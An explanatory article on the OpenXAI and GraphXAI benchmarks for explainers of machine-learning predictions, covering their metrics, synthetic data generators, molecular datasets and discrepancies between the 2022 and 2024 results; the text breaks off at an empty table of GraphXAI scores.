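# OpenXAI and GraphXAI: two benchmarks for explanations of machine-learning predictions

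## How OpenXAI scores an explanation

OpenXAI and GraphXAI are open-source benchmarks for explanations of machine-learning predictions. A neural network that rejects a loan application outputs only a probability, so neither the applicant nor the bank can see whether income, age or an old debt led to the rejection. After a model is trained, a separate method called an explainer can produce a post hoc explanation of such a prediction. Many explainers produce feature attributions, which give each input feature, such as income, a number for its influence on one prediction. OpenXAI scores explainers of this kind on tabular data. GraphXAI scores explainers for graph neural networks, which predict properties of nodes or whole graphs by passing information along the edges. In a graph of a molecule, for instance, the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds.

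Himabindu Lakkaraju's AI4LIFE group and Marinka Zitnik's laboratory, both at Harvard, built the two benchmarks, and Chirag Agarwal is first author on both. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) presented the tabular benchmark at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. A somewhat different team later reissued it with new code, retrained models and new scores (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, *OpenXAI*, 2022, revised 2024). *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks* (Agarwal, Queen and colleagues, 2022) introduced GraphXAI and appeared in the journal *Scientific Data* in 2023.

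Researchers built OpenXAI and GraphXAI for much the same reason. Many explainers had been proposed, but each had been tested on different data, models and metrics. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study in which David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola showed that several explainers gave unstable results on images of handwritten digits. Nobody could tell whether the finding held for other data. The Captum library mainly supplied explainers rather than comparing them, and the Quantus library offered metrics but no public rankings. Graph researchers had even less to work with, since the standard collections of graph data could test how well a model predicts but held no correct explanations to test an explainer against.

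### Explainers that disagree

The explainers also gave conflicting explanations. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who used explainers in their daily work. Of these, 22 almost always ran several explainers on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. One data scientist recalled a loan denial where one explanation showed a bankruptcy favoring denial and another showed it favoring approval.

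The same team then measured the disagreement. On a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of explainers sometimes ranked the features in negatively correlated orders. When the team showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, in 86% of the responses they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favorite method, or didn't know.

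Disagreement between explainers does not show which one is wrong, or even that any of them is, because they may measure different things. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes reducing disagreement by making consensus among explainers part of the model's training objective. But explainers can agree and all be wrong. OpenXAI instead scores each explainer separately.

OpenXAI includes six explanation methods. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of an input, records the model's prediction for each, and fits a linear model to the results. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. SHAP divides the prediction among the features using Shapley values, a game-theory rule for splitting a joint payoff according to each player's contribution. Vanilla Gradients takes the derivative of the model's output with respect to each feature, which is the rate at which the output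 changes as that feature changes. Gradient x Input multiplies each derivative by the feature's value. SmoothGrad averages the derivatives over many noisy copies of the input. Integrated Gradients averages them along a straight path from a reference input to the actual one. Its usual form then multiplies each average by the difference between the feature's actual and reference values, but the 2024 revision switches this step off.

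LIME and SHAP need only the model's predictions, so they work even when the model's internals are secret. The other four methods need its gradients. OpenXAI also runs a random baseline that any useful explainer should beat. It assigns each feature a random number.

### What counts as the right answer

One way to score an explanation is to compare it with a known answer. Researchers can build a dataset in which they decide which features determine the labels, train a model on it, and check whether the explainer picks out those features. In *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, a paper on graph neural networks, Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) objected that the model may have learned something other than the known answer, and an explainer is supposed to describe the model rather than the data.

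Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the objection with four features. Suppose the labels depend only on A and B, but C closely tracks A and D closely tracks B. A model can then base its predictions on C and D and still be very accurate. An explainer that correctly reports C and D gets no credit against the answer key, while one that wrongly reports A and B gets full credit. The problem gets worse as the rule that produces the labels gets more complicated.

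Agarwal and colleagues describe further difficulties with graphs in the GraphXAI paper. A graph may contain several patterns that each justify its label, and the model may have learned only one of them. A weak model may have missed the intended pattern. In some of the older test datasets, a random node or edge was enough to recover the "correct" explanation, so a good score meant little.

OpenXAI addresses this objection in two ways. Its synthetic data generator makes the features independent of one another, so no feature C can stand in for A. For logistic regression, the benchmark can also use the model's own coefficients as the correct answer. Such a model multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. The objection does not apply in this case because the coefficients are a complete record of what the model relies on.

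However, the second defense works only for models this simple, and it assumes one particular meaning of "influence." A coefficient gives the effect of changing a feature by one unit, which is the same for every applicant. Gradient x Input measures something closer to what this applicant's value contributed, so a feature whose value is zero gets no influence, however large its coefficient. Both meanings are defensible, but Gradient x Input scores lower when explanations are compared with the coefficients.

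### Six measures of agreement

When a ground-truth explanation is available, OpenXAI compares other explanations with it using six metrics. Krishna and colleagues had designed these metrics to compare two explainers, and OpenXAI replaces one explainer's output with the ground-truth explanation.

The six metrics closely follow the interviews. When asked what they would call a disagreement, 21 of the 25 data scientists named different sets of top features, 19 different signs, 18 a different order among the top features, and 16 a different order among particular features they cared about. All but one thought that values from different explainers are not directly comparable, since LIME returns the coefficients of a fitted model and SHAP returns shares of a prediction. The metrics therefore use only the ranks and signs of attributions. They rank features by magnitude, so −1.0 ranks above 0.5.

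The simplest is feature agreement. For an explanation $e$ and a ground truth $g$, it is the share of the top-K features that the two have in common:

$$FA = \frac{|\,top_K(e) \cap top_K(g)\,|}{K}$$

The next three metrics in the table add conditions to this one. The last two look at the whole ranking.

Take a logistic regression with the coefficients A 2.0, B −1.0, C 0.5 and D 0.1, and an explainer that returns C 0.9, A 0.6, B −0.3 and D 0.05. With K = 2 for the top-K metrics, the scores are these:

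| Metric | What it measures | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement (FA) | Share of top-K features in common | 1/2 |
| Rank agreement (RA) | Share in common and at the same rank | 0 |
| Sign agreement (SA) | Share in common and with the same sign | 1/2 |
| Signed rank agreement (SRA) | Share in common with the same rank and sign | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement (PRA) | Share of all feature pairs in the same relative order | 4/6 |
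| Rank correlation (RC) | Spearman's correlation between the two rankings | 0.4 |

The true top two features are A and B, while the explanation's are C and A. They share only A, which gives an FA of 1/2. A has a positive sign in both lists, so SA is also 1/2. But A comes first in one list and second in the other, so RA and SRA are both 0.

Four features make six pairs. The explanation wrongly ranks C above A and B, but orders the other four pairs correctly. For the rank correlation, A and B are each one place off, C is two places off and D is correctly placed. The squared differences sum to 6, so Spearman's formula gives 1 − (6 × 6)/(4 × 15) = 0.4.

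The explainer in this example arguably made a single mistake, moving C from third place to first. PRA penalizes this fairly lightly, but RA penalizes it more heavily because the move pushes A and B down one place each and RA gives no credit for a near miss. Even at K = 3, where FA and SA both reach 1, RA is still 0.

The choice of K affects FA, RA, SA and SRA. According to OpenXAI's papers, the benchmark avoids relying on a single K by averaging each of these scores over the test inputs at every possible K, plotting the averages against K, and reporting the area under the curve. PRA and RC don't need this step because they use all the features at once.

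Even a random ranking has an area of about one half. FA is 1 for any explanation when K covers all d features, and for smaller K, a random ranking's top K features include on average a fraction K/d of the true top K. In the 2022 results for HELOC, a dataset of home-equity credit applications with 23 features, the random baseline has an FA of 0.498. The best explainers there score 0.957, which Agarwal and colleagues call perfect. A perfect explanation would get 0.957 rather than 1 if the area, which spans 22 steps, is divided by 23 features.

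The 2024 revision describes the same procedure, but Agarwal and colleagues report an FA of only 0.149 for the random baseline on HELOC. Averaging over just the top quarter of the features would give about 0.152, so they probably computed the 2024 scores that way. Either way, FA scores from 2022 and 2024 are not on the same scale.

### Scoring without a right answer

A neural network has no short list of coefficients to check an explanation against. For such models, OpenXAI measures faithfulness by adding noise to some of the features and recording how much the prediction changes. If an explanation correctly identifies the features that matter, the prediction should change a lot when noise is added to those features and little when it is added to the rest.

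The noise procedure comes from Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, who disturbed only the features outside the top K. OpenXAI uses both versions. The Prediction Gap on Important feature perturbation (PGI) adds Gaussian noise to the top-K features and holds the others fixed. The Prediction Gap on Unimportant feature perturbation (PGU) does the reverse. With $f(x)$ for the model's predicted probability on input $x$, and $x'$ for a noisy copy, the formulas are

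$$PGI = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \text{noise in top-}K}\,|f(x) - f(x')|$$

$$PGU = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \text{noise outside top-}K}\,|f(x) - f(x')|$$

A good explanation has a high PGI and a low PGU. In the 2024 revision, the benchmark rescales features by their minimum and maximum, adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and averages over 100 noisy copies. Discrete features can't change by small amounts, so the benchmark instead flips them with a probability of about 8%, which produces the same average amount of change. As with FA, the papers describe the reported score as an area over values of K.

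In the earlier example, PGU shows the explanation's mistake more clearly than PGI. The explanation ranked C and A highest, but the correct top two were A and B. Noise of 0.1 in C and A typically shifts the model's weighted sum by 0.206, compared with 0.224 for A and B, so PGI would barely reflect the mistake. The difference is small because A dominates the model and both pairs include it. PGU adds noise to the leftover features instead. Noise in B and D shifts the sum by 0.100, about twice the 0.051 for C and D, which the correct explanation would leave over.

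Neither metric needs ground truth, so both apply to any model that outputs probabilities. They test how the model responds to small changes in the input. If a model applies a sharp income cutoff and an applicant's income is far from it, noise of this size will rarely move the income across the cutoff. Income will then look unimportant, even though it may have determined the prediction.

### Stability

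An explanation that changes completely when an applicant's income changes by a cent is hard to trust. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had proposed measuring this instability by dividing the change in the explanation by the change in the input and taking the largest value over similar inputs.

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, found that this ratio assumes, sometimes wrongly, that the model treats similar inputs in similar ways. They trained a small neural network on a toy dataset and slightly perturbed its inputs. The predicted class stayed the same, but for some of the perturbed points the network's internal representation moved far from the original and close to that of the other class. A faithful explanation should change in such a case, but the older ratio would penalize that change.

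Their answer was to measure the change in the explanation against three different yardsticks. Relative Input Stability (RIS) uses the change in the input, Relative Representation Stability (RRS) the change in the model's internal representation, and Relative Output Stability (ROS) the change in its output. In the form that the 2024 revision gives them, they are

$$RIS = \frac{\|x\|}{\|e_x\|}\,\max_{x'} \frac{\|e_x - e_{x'}\|}{\|x - x'\|}$$

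$$RRS = \frac{\|L_x\|}{\|e_x\|}\,\max_{x'} \frac{\|e_x - e_{x'}\|}{\|L_x - L_{x'}\|}$$

$$ROS = \frac{\|f(x)\|}{\|e_x\|}\,\max_{x'} \frac{\|e_x - e_{x'}\|}{\|f(x) - f(x')\|}$$

Here $e_x$ is the explanation for input $x$, $L_x$ is the output of the network's first layer, and the double bars denote a vector's length. The 2022 paper divided feature by feature instead of by vector length. The maximum runs over nearby inputs $x'$ with the same predicted class as $x$. The revision draws 1,000 nearby inputs, with noise of only 0.00001, and keeps 100 that share the original prediction.

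The factor in front converts absolute changes to relative ones, so that explainers that produce large numbers can be compared fairly with those that produce small ones. Suppose an input of length 2 changes by 0.0001, or 0.005%, and its explanation, of length 1, changes by 0.001, or 0.1%. In relative terms, the explanation has changed 20 times as much as the input, so RIS is 20. Despite their names, all three metrics measure instability, so lower is better. The scores span many orders of magnitude, and OpenXAI reports their logarithms.

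All three still begin by disturbing the input, which is why *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) groups them with other input-level measures. They would also all give a perfect score to an explainer that returned the same numbers for every input. Those numbers might be correct for a logistic regression, since its coefficients never change, but they would usually be wrong for a neural network. A stability score therefore means little without a faithfulness score. A single neighbor can also determine the ROS score, because the denominator comes close to zero where the model's output is nearly flat, and the metric keeps the worst case.

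### Fairness, and the count of metrics

Fairness in OpenXAI concerns the explanations, not the model's decisions. Dai and colleagues give the example of a doctor using a diagnostic model that wrongly relies on irrelevant details like the hospital's name. For male patients, the explanations reveal this reliance, and the doctor learns to distrust the model. For female patients, they wrongly point to fever and heart rate, so the doctor trusts the model and misdiagnoses women more often than men. The model is equally bad for both groups, and the harm comes from the difference in explanation quality.

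To detect such differences, OpenXAI takes any of its faithfulness or stability metrics, averages it separately over two groups, such as men and women, and compares the averages. For a metric $M$ the quantity of interest is the gap

$$|\,\overline{M}_{\text{group 1}} - \overline{M}_{\text{group 2}}\,|$$

and a large gap counts as evidence of unfairness. The papers name no threshold for "large." Dai and colleagues had used a significance test, and found a significant gap in 30 of 162 combinations of dataset, model, explainer and metric. Chance alone would produce about eight at the usual 5% level, so some of the gaps are very likely real. They were more common for neural networks than for logistic regression on the faithfulness and stability measures, and a gap on one metric was a poor guide to gaps on the others.

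A gap can also come from where the model's predictions fall. Noise changes a logistic regression's prediction most when the prediction is near 50% and hardly at all when it is near 0% or 100%. If one group's predictions cluster near 50% and the other's near 0% or 100%, their PGU scores will differ even when every explanation is perfect.

The fairness comparison also explains why the number of metrics differs between versions of OpenXAI. There are eight metrics for faithfulness (the six agreement metrics, PGI and PGU) and three for stability, for a total of eleven. In 2022, Agarwal and colleagues also counted a fairness version of each, for a total of twenty-two. The abstract of the 2024 revision gives the number as eleven, but the body still has "twenty-two" and still includes the fairness comparison.

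## OpenXAI's data, results and leaderboards

OpenXAI includes seven real datasets, all small tables with 7 to 23 features. Four are about money: German Credit (1,000 loan applicants), HELOC (9,871 applications for home-equity credit), Give Me Some Credit (102,209 borrowers) and Adult Income (48,842 people, labeled by whether they earn more than $50,000 a year). COMPAS covers 18,876 criminal defendants. The last two, Pima Indians Diabetes and the Framingham heart study, are medical, and Agarwal and colleagues added them after a reviewer complained that the others came from too few fields.

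For each dataset, the team trained a logistic regression and a neural network with two hidden layers of 100 units. In 2022 the neural networks were barely more accurate than the logistic regressions (74% versus 72% on HELOC, 85% versus 84% on Adult Income), except on Pima, where accuracy was 77% versus 66%. Most of the neural-network scores therefore concern models whose extra complexity improved accuracy only slightly.

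### SynthGauss

The eighth dataset comes from SynthGauss, the benchmark's synthetic data generator. With its default settings, it works like this:

1. It places ten cluster centers in a space of 20 features. The first center has the value 6 on feature 1 and 0 on every other feature, the second has 6 on feature 2, and so on.
2. For each cluster $k$, it draws a mask $m_k$ of ones and zeros that decides which features matter there. Each feature has a 25% chance of mattering, so on average five do.
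3. For each cluster, it also draws a weight between −1 and 1 for every feature. These form the vector $w_k$.
4. To make a data point $x$, it picks a cluster at random and draws each feature from a normal distribution around the cluster's center, with a standard deviation of 1.
5. It multiplies the point's features by the weights that the mask keeps, adds up the results, and turns the sum into a probability with a sigmoid function:

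$$\pi(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_k \odot m_k)\cdot x}}$$

6. Points with a probability above the median get the label 1 and the rest get 0, which keeps the two classes the same size.

The mask is the ground-truth explanation. If cluster 4's mask keeps features 3, 8 and 15, an explainer should pick out those three for every point in cluster 4.

The sigmoid does not affect the labels. It preserves the order of the sums, so the same points would be above the median without it. Once the points are generated, the labels involve no randomness, so a model could in principle predict every label correctly.

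### Theorem 1

The masks are a fair standard for judging explanations only if the trained model has learned them. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the most accurate model will follow the correct explanation in every cluster if the features are independent, the clusters are well separated and each cluster has one correct explanation. Their proof is by contradiction. If the most accurate model relied on the wrong features in some cluster, or ranked the right ones in the wrong order, one could build a more accurate model that relied on the right features in the right order, which is impossible.

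In the body of the paper, the claim becomes that "any accurate model" will follow the ground truth, but the theorem covers only the most accurate model possible. In 2022 the logistic regression got 83% of the SynthGauss labels right and the neural network 92%, so neither was that model. The logistic regression couldn't have followed the masks anyway, because it has one set of coefficients for all ten clusters.

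The proof also assumes its key step, that the second model would be more accurate. Two models can rely on different features yet predict the same labels, which makes them equally accurate. This can easily happen on SynthGauss. In about a quarter of the clusters, the mask keeps the feature on which the center has the value 6. If that feature's weight is 0.8, it adds about 4.8 to the sum for every point in the cluster, while the other features together typically move the sum by only about 1.3. Nearly all the points then get the label 1, so a model can ignore the other features there and lose almost no accuracy.

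SynthGauss doesn't quite meet the theorem's conditions either. The features are independent within a cluster but not across the whole dataset. For example, a value near 6 on feature 1 means the point belongs to cluster 1, so feature 2 is probably near 0. An accurate model needs feature 1 to work out which weights apply, even if the mask for cluster 1 marks that feature as irrelevant. The theorem also requires points in different clusters to be much farther apart than points in the same cluster. At the default settings, the typical distance is about 10.6 between clusters and 6.3 within a cluster.

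A model trained on SynthGauss may still follow the masks fairly closely, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this, so it has to be tested on the trained model.

### Coefficients as the answer key

The published agreement scores don't use the masks. The main text of the paper implies that they do, but in the appendix Agarwal and colleagues give the ground truth as the coefficients of the logistic regression. The SynthGauss scores support the appendix. Vanilla Gradients gets a perfect rank correlation there, which would be impossible against ten different masks because, for a logistic regression, it ranks the features the same way for every input.

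With this answer key, some explainers get perfect scores by construction. A logistic regression $f$ with coefficients $\beta$ has the derivative

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} = f(x)\,(1 - f(x))\,\beta_j$$

The factor $f(x)(1 - f(x))$ is positive and the same for every feature, so the derivatives have the same order and the same signs as the coefficients. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, as OpenXAI runs them, only average such derivatives. A perfect score for any of the three methods mainly confirms that the code computes a gradient correctly. Similarly, LIME comes close to a perfect score because it fits a linear model to a function that is already nearly linear.

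Gradient x Input and SHAP score lower because they measure a feature's contribution, which for a logistic regression is roughly the coefficient times the feature's value. For example, suppose a model has coefficients of 2 for income and 0.5 for debt, and an applicant has a rescaled income of 0.1 and a rescaled debt of 0.9. Income has the larger coefficient, but debt has the larger contribution, at 0.45 compared with 0.2 for income.

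The penalty can push a method's score below the random baseline. In the 2024 revision, on Give Me Some Credit, Gradient x Input has a feature agreement (FA) of 0.124 and SHAP has 0.140, while the random baseline has 0.197. These scores do not show that SHAP is worse than random numbers. On COMPAS, Gradient x Input and SHAP have the same FA, 0.311, as expected if both measure contributions.

PGI and PGU add noise to features and measure how much the prediction changes. In a logistic regression, equal amounts of noise in two continuous features shift the model's sum in proportion to their coefficients, so these metrics also give better scores to explainers that rank features by coefficient and aren't an independent check. The neural-network scores are more informative. Gradient x Input has the best PGI for the neural network on German Credit in both 2022 and 2024, one of the few findings that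 didn't change.

### The 2022 results and the 2024 revision

In 2022 Agarwal and colleagues reported that LIME was best at getting the signs of features right, leading by 61.6% in sign agreement (SA), and that SmoothGrad was the most faithful explainer, leading by 43% in PGU. Neither result held in the revision. The table gives the scores for logistic regression on COMPAS. Higher is better for SA, and lower is better for PGU and RIS, the input-stability metric.

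| Explainer | SA 2022 | SA 2024 | PGU 2022 | PGU 2024 | Log RIS 2022 | Log RIS 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | 0.245 | 0.107 | 0.021 | 0.072 | 7.88 | 13.11 |
| Vanilla Gradients | 0.790 | 1.000 | 0.025 | 0.055 | 4.77 | 2.33 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.790 | 1.000 | 0.025 | 0.055 | 4.33 | 1.49 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.299 | 1.000 | 0.007 | 0.055 | −1.10 | 11.39 |
| LIME | 0.836 | 0.999 | 0.026 | 0.055 | 4.24 | 10.64 |
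| Gradient x Input | 0.507 | 0.311 | 0.020 | 0.070 | 2.98 | 2.41 |
| SHAP | 0.527 | 0.310 | 0.020 | 0.069 | 3.12 | 10.02 |

Between the two sets of scores, the team retrained the models, rescaled the features, and scored 1,000 test inputs instead of the whole test set. They also doubled the noise for PGI and PGU, cut the noise for stability to 0.00001, and rewrote the stability formulas. Agarwal and colleagues do not explain in the revision why the scores changed.

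Some of the 2022 scores, however, can't be right under any settings. On Adult Income, Vanilla Gradients and SmoothGrad both ranked the features exactly as the coefficients do, so they had the same top-K features for every K and should have had the same PGU, apart from chance. But Vanilla Gradients scored 0.070 and SmoothGrad scored 0.008. In 2024, both scored 0.065.

The 2022 results may have gone wrong on signs because the code computed gradients for whichever class the model predicted. This is an inference from the scores, and the papers don't confirm it. The gradient of the probability of class 0 has the opposite sign to that of class 1, so Vanilla Gradients would have had the right signs only for inputs that the model put in class 1. Dividing its SA by its FA gives 49% on HELOC, where the classes are balanced, 15% on Adult Income, where most people earn less than $50,000, and 2% on Framingham,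 where few people develop heart disease. These are plausible shares of class 1 predictions. If this inference is right, LIME's lead on signs came from a difference in convention.

SmoothGrad seems to have had a different problem. Its SA on COMPAS was 0.299 with a standard error of zero, so SA was the same for every defendant, whatever the model predicted. That would happen if the code dropped all the minus signs. Dropping them lowers SA but may have helped SmoothGrad on PGU. If the PGU code sorted features by signed value instead of absolute value, it would have put strongly negative features at the bottom of the list, and only explanations without negative values would have been sorted correctly.

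LIME's results can be used to check this, because LIME kept its minus signs. SmoothGrad's SA implies that the most influential coefficients were mostly positive on Adult Income and mostly negative on HELOC. If so, LIME should have done well on Adult Income and badly on HELOC, and it did. Its PGU on Adult Income was 0.014, close to SmoothGrad's 0.008 and far better than the random baseline's 0.053. On HELOC it was 0.042, worse than the random baseline's 0.033. SmoothGrad's reputation as the most faithful explainer in the 2022 results was therefore probably due to a bug.

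The fairness results also changed. In 2022, Gradient x Input showed the smallest gap in PGU between men and women on both German Credit and Adult Income, and Agarwal and colleagues suggested that it traded faithfulness for fairness. In 2024, it was among the worst on Adult Income. The evidence for the 2022 ranking was already weak. On OpenXAI's public leaderboard, which still has scores from 2022, the PGU gaps for logistic regression on Adult Income range only from 0.001 to 0.006, and Gradient x Input does not have the smallest.

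### Why the stability scores reversed

SmoothGrad went from the most stable explainer to one of the least stable. On German Credit with logistic regression, its log RIS rose from −4.78 to 8.87. The size of the noise probably explains most of this change, though this is also an inference from the formulas and scores.

RIS divides the relative change in the explanation by the relative change in the input. The random baseline draws new numbers each time, so its explanation changes by roughly 100% however little the input changes. With noise of 0.00001, the input changes by roughly one part in 100,000, so the ratio is about 100,000 and its natural logarithm is 11.5. The random baseline's scores in 2024 range from 11.47 to 13.11.

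The same arithmetic affects any explainer that relies on random sampling, as SmoothGrad, LIME and SHAP do. Running one of them twice on the same applicant gives slightly different numbers. A 10% difference produces a log RIS of about 9.2 even when the input has hardly changed, and a 1% difference produces one of about 6.9.

The 2024 scores show this same split. For logistic regression on HELOC, Adult Income, COMPAS and Give Me Some Credit, the three explainers that don't use sampling have a log RIS between 1.25 and 3.79, while SmoothGrad, SHAP and LIME are all between 9.25 and 11.41.

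RIS is supposed to measure sensitivity to the input, which is different from variation between runs. That variation is still a real defect, because an applicant could reasonably complain about getting a different explanation on a second try. The score also depends heavily on the noise level, which is arbitrary. Raising it from 0.00001 to 0.001 would lower a sampling explainer's log RIS by about 4.6 without improving the explainer. Using the same random draws for both inputs would largely remove the problem.

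A few of the neural-network scores are even stranger. For example, on SynthGauss, SmoothGrad has a log RIS of 31.27, far above the random baseline's 11.58. RIS divides by the length of the explanation vector, so it can become huge where the model's gradients are almost zero. The reported standard error is 1.00, which on a logarithmic scale probably means it is as large as the average itself. That happens when one of the 1,000 inputs accounts for nearly all of the average.

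### The leaderboards

OpenXAI publishes a leaderboard for each model on six of the eight datasets, leaving out the two medical ones. To enter, researchers load a dataset and a pre-trained model from OpenXAI, run their explainer, compute the metrics, and submit the scores and a link to their code through an online form. Agarwal and colleagues say they check the code and results before adding an entry.

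In January 2026, the leaderboard page listed only the six explainers that come with OpenXAI. It still showed scores from 2022, including those that the revision overturned. Its PGI and PGU scores came from an early version of the paper and were often several times larger than those in the January 2023 version. For example, SmoothGrad's PGU on Adult Income was 0.082 on the page and 0.008 in the later version.

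The page also contains errors of its own:

- Under German Credit with logistic regression, the faithfulness scores for Gradient x Input repeat its SynthGauss scores digit for digit. The page therefore shows an FA of 0.785, while the paper has 0.126, which is below the random baseline.
- Under HELOC with logistic regression, the PGI and PGU columns are the reverse of those in the paper. LIME looks like the most faithful explainer there and SmoothGrad the least, when the paper's numbers show the opposite.
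- For the neural networks, the columns for output stability (ROS) and representation stability (RRS) are also the reverse of those in the paper.
- For the neural network on Adult Income, the fairness column for ROS contains only "TBD."

The page also ranks stability scores in the wrong order. It treats values closest to zero as best, but the scores are logarithms, and a negative score means that the explanation changed less than the input. On German Credit with logistic regression, SmoothGrad therefore ranks last with −4.78, even though its explanation changed less than 1% as much as the input. The 2024 revision corrects this by counting lower values as better.

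As of November 2025, the commands on OpenXAI's home page also differ from those in the 2024 revision. When testing a new explainer, it is safest to rerun the six built-in explainers with the same code, because comparing new scores with the public leaderboard would mix different noise levels, stability formulas and ranges of K.

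## GraphXAI and explanations of graph neural networks

A loan model for tabular data uses only the applicant's own features, but a graph neural network (GNN) also uses a node's neighbors and the links between them, so an explanation has to cover those too. In GraphXAI, an explanation is a mask, which is a list of numbers marking which parts of the input mattered. A node mask has one number per node, an edge mask one per edge, and a feature mask one per feature. The node and edge masks cover only the part of the graph that can affect the prediction. In a GNN with three layers, information travels along at most three edges, so the masks leave out nodes farther away than that.

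Agarwal and colleagues built GraphXAI because earlier test data had three faults: some labels had several valid reasons, weak models could miss the intended pattern, and a random node or edge sometimes recovered the "correct" explanation. The first fault can occur even with a simple pattern. Researchers often plant "houses", each a square with a triangle on top, in random graphs and treat the whole house as the correct explanation. In *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021) trained a GNN to recognize a node's position in a house, then gave it only parts of the house as input. For nodes at the house's left shoulder, either the triangle or the square alone was enough for the right prediction in nearly all cases. An explainer that returned only the triangle for these nodes would lose points for a reasonable answer.

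### How ShapeGGen builds a graph

To avoid these faults, Agarwal and colleagues wrote ShapeGGen, a generator that builds a large graph around copies of a small pattern, or motif. With the settings for its standard graph, SG-Base, it works like this:

1. It makes 1,200 copies of the motif, a house with five nodes. Users can choose another motif, such as a triangle.
2. It adds about six nodes around each house and links each of them to one node of the house. House nodes that already have many links are more likely to get new ones, as in many real networks.
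3. It links some of the resulting groups to each other, with a connection probability of 0.006. It discards any link that would put a node next to more than two houses.
4. It keeps the largest connected piece, which has 13,150 nodes.
5. It counts the houses that a node's direct neighbors belong to and subtracts one. A node next to one house gets the label 0, and a node next to two gets the label 1.
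6. It gives each node 11 features. Four are informative, meaning that ShapeGGen draws them from distributions that depend on the node's label. Most of the others are noise.
7. It adds a protected feature, which stands for an attribute such as gender or race. This starts out equal to the label and flips with a probability that the user sets. At 0.5 it has no relation to the label. In the "unfair" graph, SG-Unfair, the probability is 0.75, so the feature usually takes the opposite value.
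8. It adjusts the noise features to make the graph homophilic or heterophilic.

Homophily normally means that linked nodes tend to share a label. ShapeGGen's homophily setting instead makes linked nodes with the same label more similar in their features, or less similar if the user wants a heterophilic graph, without changing the links or labels. SG-Base and its heterophilic counterpart have the same numbers of nodes, edges and nodes per class, so comparing them tests the effect of feature similarity, not of homophily in the usual sense.

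The ground-truth feature mask marks the four informative features. The node mask marks every house node within three steps of the node whose label the GNN predicts, and the edge mask marks the edges that connect those house nodes to each other or to the predicted node. But labels depend only on houses one step away. If a node is next to one house and a second house starts two steps away, the second house has no effect on the label, yet up to four of its nodes count as part of the correct explanation.

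### Molecules

GraphXAI also includes real molecules, with ground truth based on chemical knowledge. The MUTAG dataset contains molecules labeled by whether they cause mutations in a species of *Salmonella*. Chemists had already identified groups of atoms that tend to make a molecule mutagenic, such as NO₂. Agarwal and colleagues started with 4,337 molecules and kept the 1,768 whose labels matched the presence or absence of the groups they had chosen, dropping about 59%. In the remaining molecules, these groups predict the labels perfectly. GraphXAI locates the groups by substructure matching, as *Discrete Diffusion-Based Model-Level Explanation of Heterogeneous GNNs with Node Features* (2025) notes.

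The other two molecular datasets in the published test don't need this step because the pattern defines the label. In Benzene (12,000 molecules), the GNN predicts whether a molecule contains a benzene ring, and the ring's atoms are the ground truth. If a molecule has several rings, each counts as a correct explanation. In Fluoride Carbonyl (8,671 molecules), positive molecules contain both a fluoride atom and a carbonyl group, which is a carbon atom double-bonded to an oxygen atom. GraphXAI also provides graphs of bank clients and criminal defendants, but these have no ground truth.

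### The metrics

Graph explanation accuracy (GEA) measures how well the explanation's mask $M^p$ overlaps with a ground-truth mask $M^g$. It uses the Jaccard index, which is the number of elements in both masks divided by the number in either:

$$GEA = \max_{M^g} \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}$$

Here TP is the number of correct elements in the explanation, FP the number of wrong ones, and FN the number of correct ones missing from it. If the true motif is nodes 1 to 5 and the explainer returns nodes 1, 2, 3 and 6, then TP is 3, FP is 1 and FN is 2, so the accuracy is 3/(3 + 1 + 2) = 0.5. The maximum means that only the best match counts when there are several valid explanations.

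Graph explanation unfaithfulness (GEF) needs no ground truth. It compares the GNN's predicted probabilities for the original graph $S$ with those for a reduced graph $S'$, which keeps only the elements that the explanation ranks highest:

$$GEF = 1 - e^{-KL(f(S)\,\|\,f(S'))}$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If the GNN assigns a class a probability of 90% on the full graph and 60% on the reduced one, the divergence is 0.226 and the GEF is 0.20. A GEF of 0 means the prediction did not change.

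The other three metrics are

$$GES = \max_{S'} D(M_S, M_{S'})$$

$$GECF = D(M_S, M_{S_{\text{flipped}}})$$

$$GEGF = |\,SP(\hat{y}) - SP(\hat{y}_{\text{reduced}})\,|$$

$D$ is the cosine distance between two masks, which is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are unrelated. Instability (GES) is the largest distance between the explanation of a graph and those of slightly altered copies on which the GNN behaves almost identically. Unlike OpenXAI's stability metrics, it does not divide by the size of the change.

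Counterfactual fairness mismatch (GECF) is the distance between the explanations before and after flipping the protected feature. Group fairness mismatch (GEGF) is the difference in statistical parity (SP) between predictions on the full graphs and on the reduced ones, where SP is the gap between two groups in how often they get the positive prediction. If the gap is 10 percentage points with the full graphs and 30 with the reduced ones, the mismatch is 0.20.

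### Eight explainers compared

Agarwal and colleagues tested eight explainers on two kinds of GNN, GIN and GCN, which combine information from neighbors in different ways. Four use gradients: Grad (the same idea as Vanilla Gradients), Integrated Gradients, GradCAM and Guided Backpropagation. GNNExplainer searches for a small mask that preserves the prediction, and PGExplainer trains a network to produce such masks. SubgraphX searches through connected pieces of the graph and scores them with Shapley values. PGMExplainer fits a simpler probabilistic model to the GNN's predictions. For every explainer, the team kept the top 25% of nodes, edges or features.

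These are the scores for node masks on SG-Base. Higher is better for accuracy, and lower is better for the rest.

| Explainer | Accuracy, GIN | Accuracy, GCN | Unfaithfulness, GIN | Unfaithfulness, GCN | Instability, GIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
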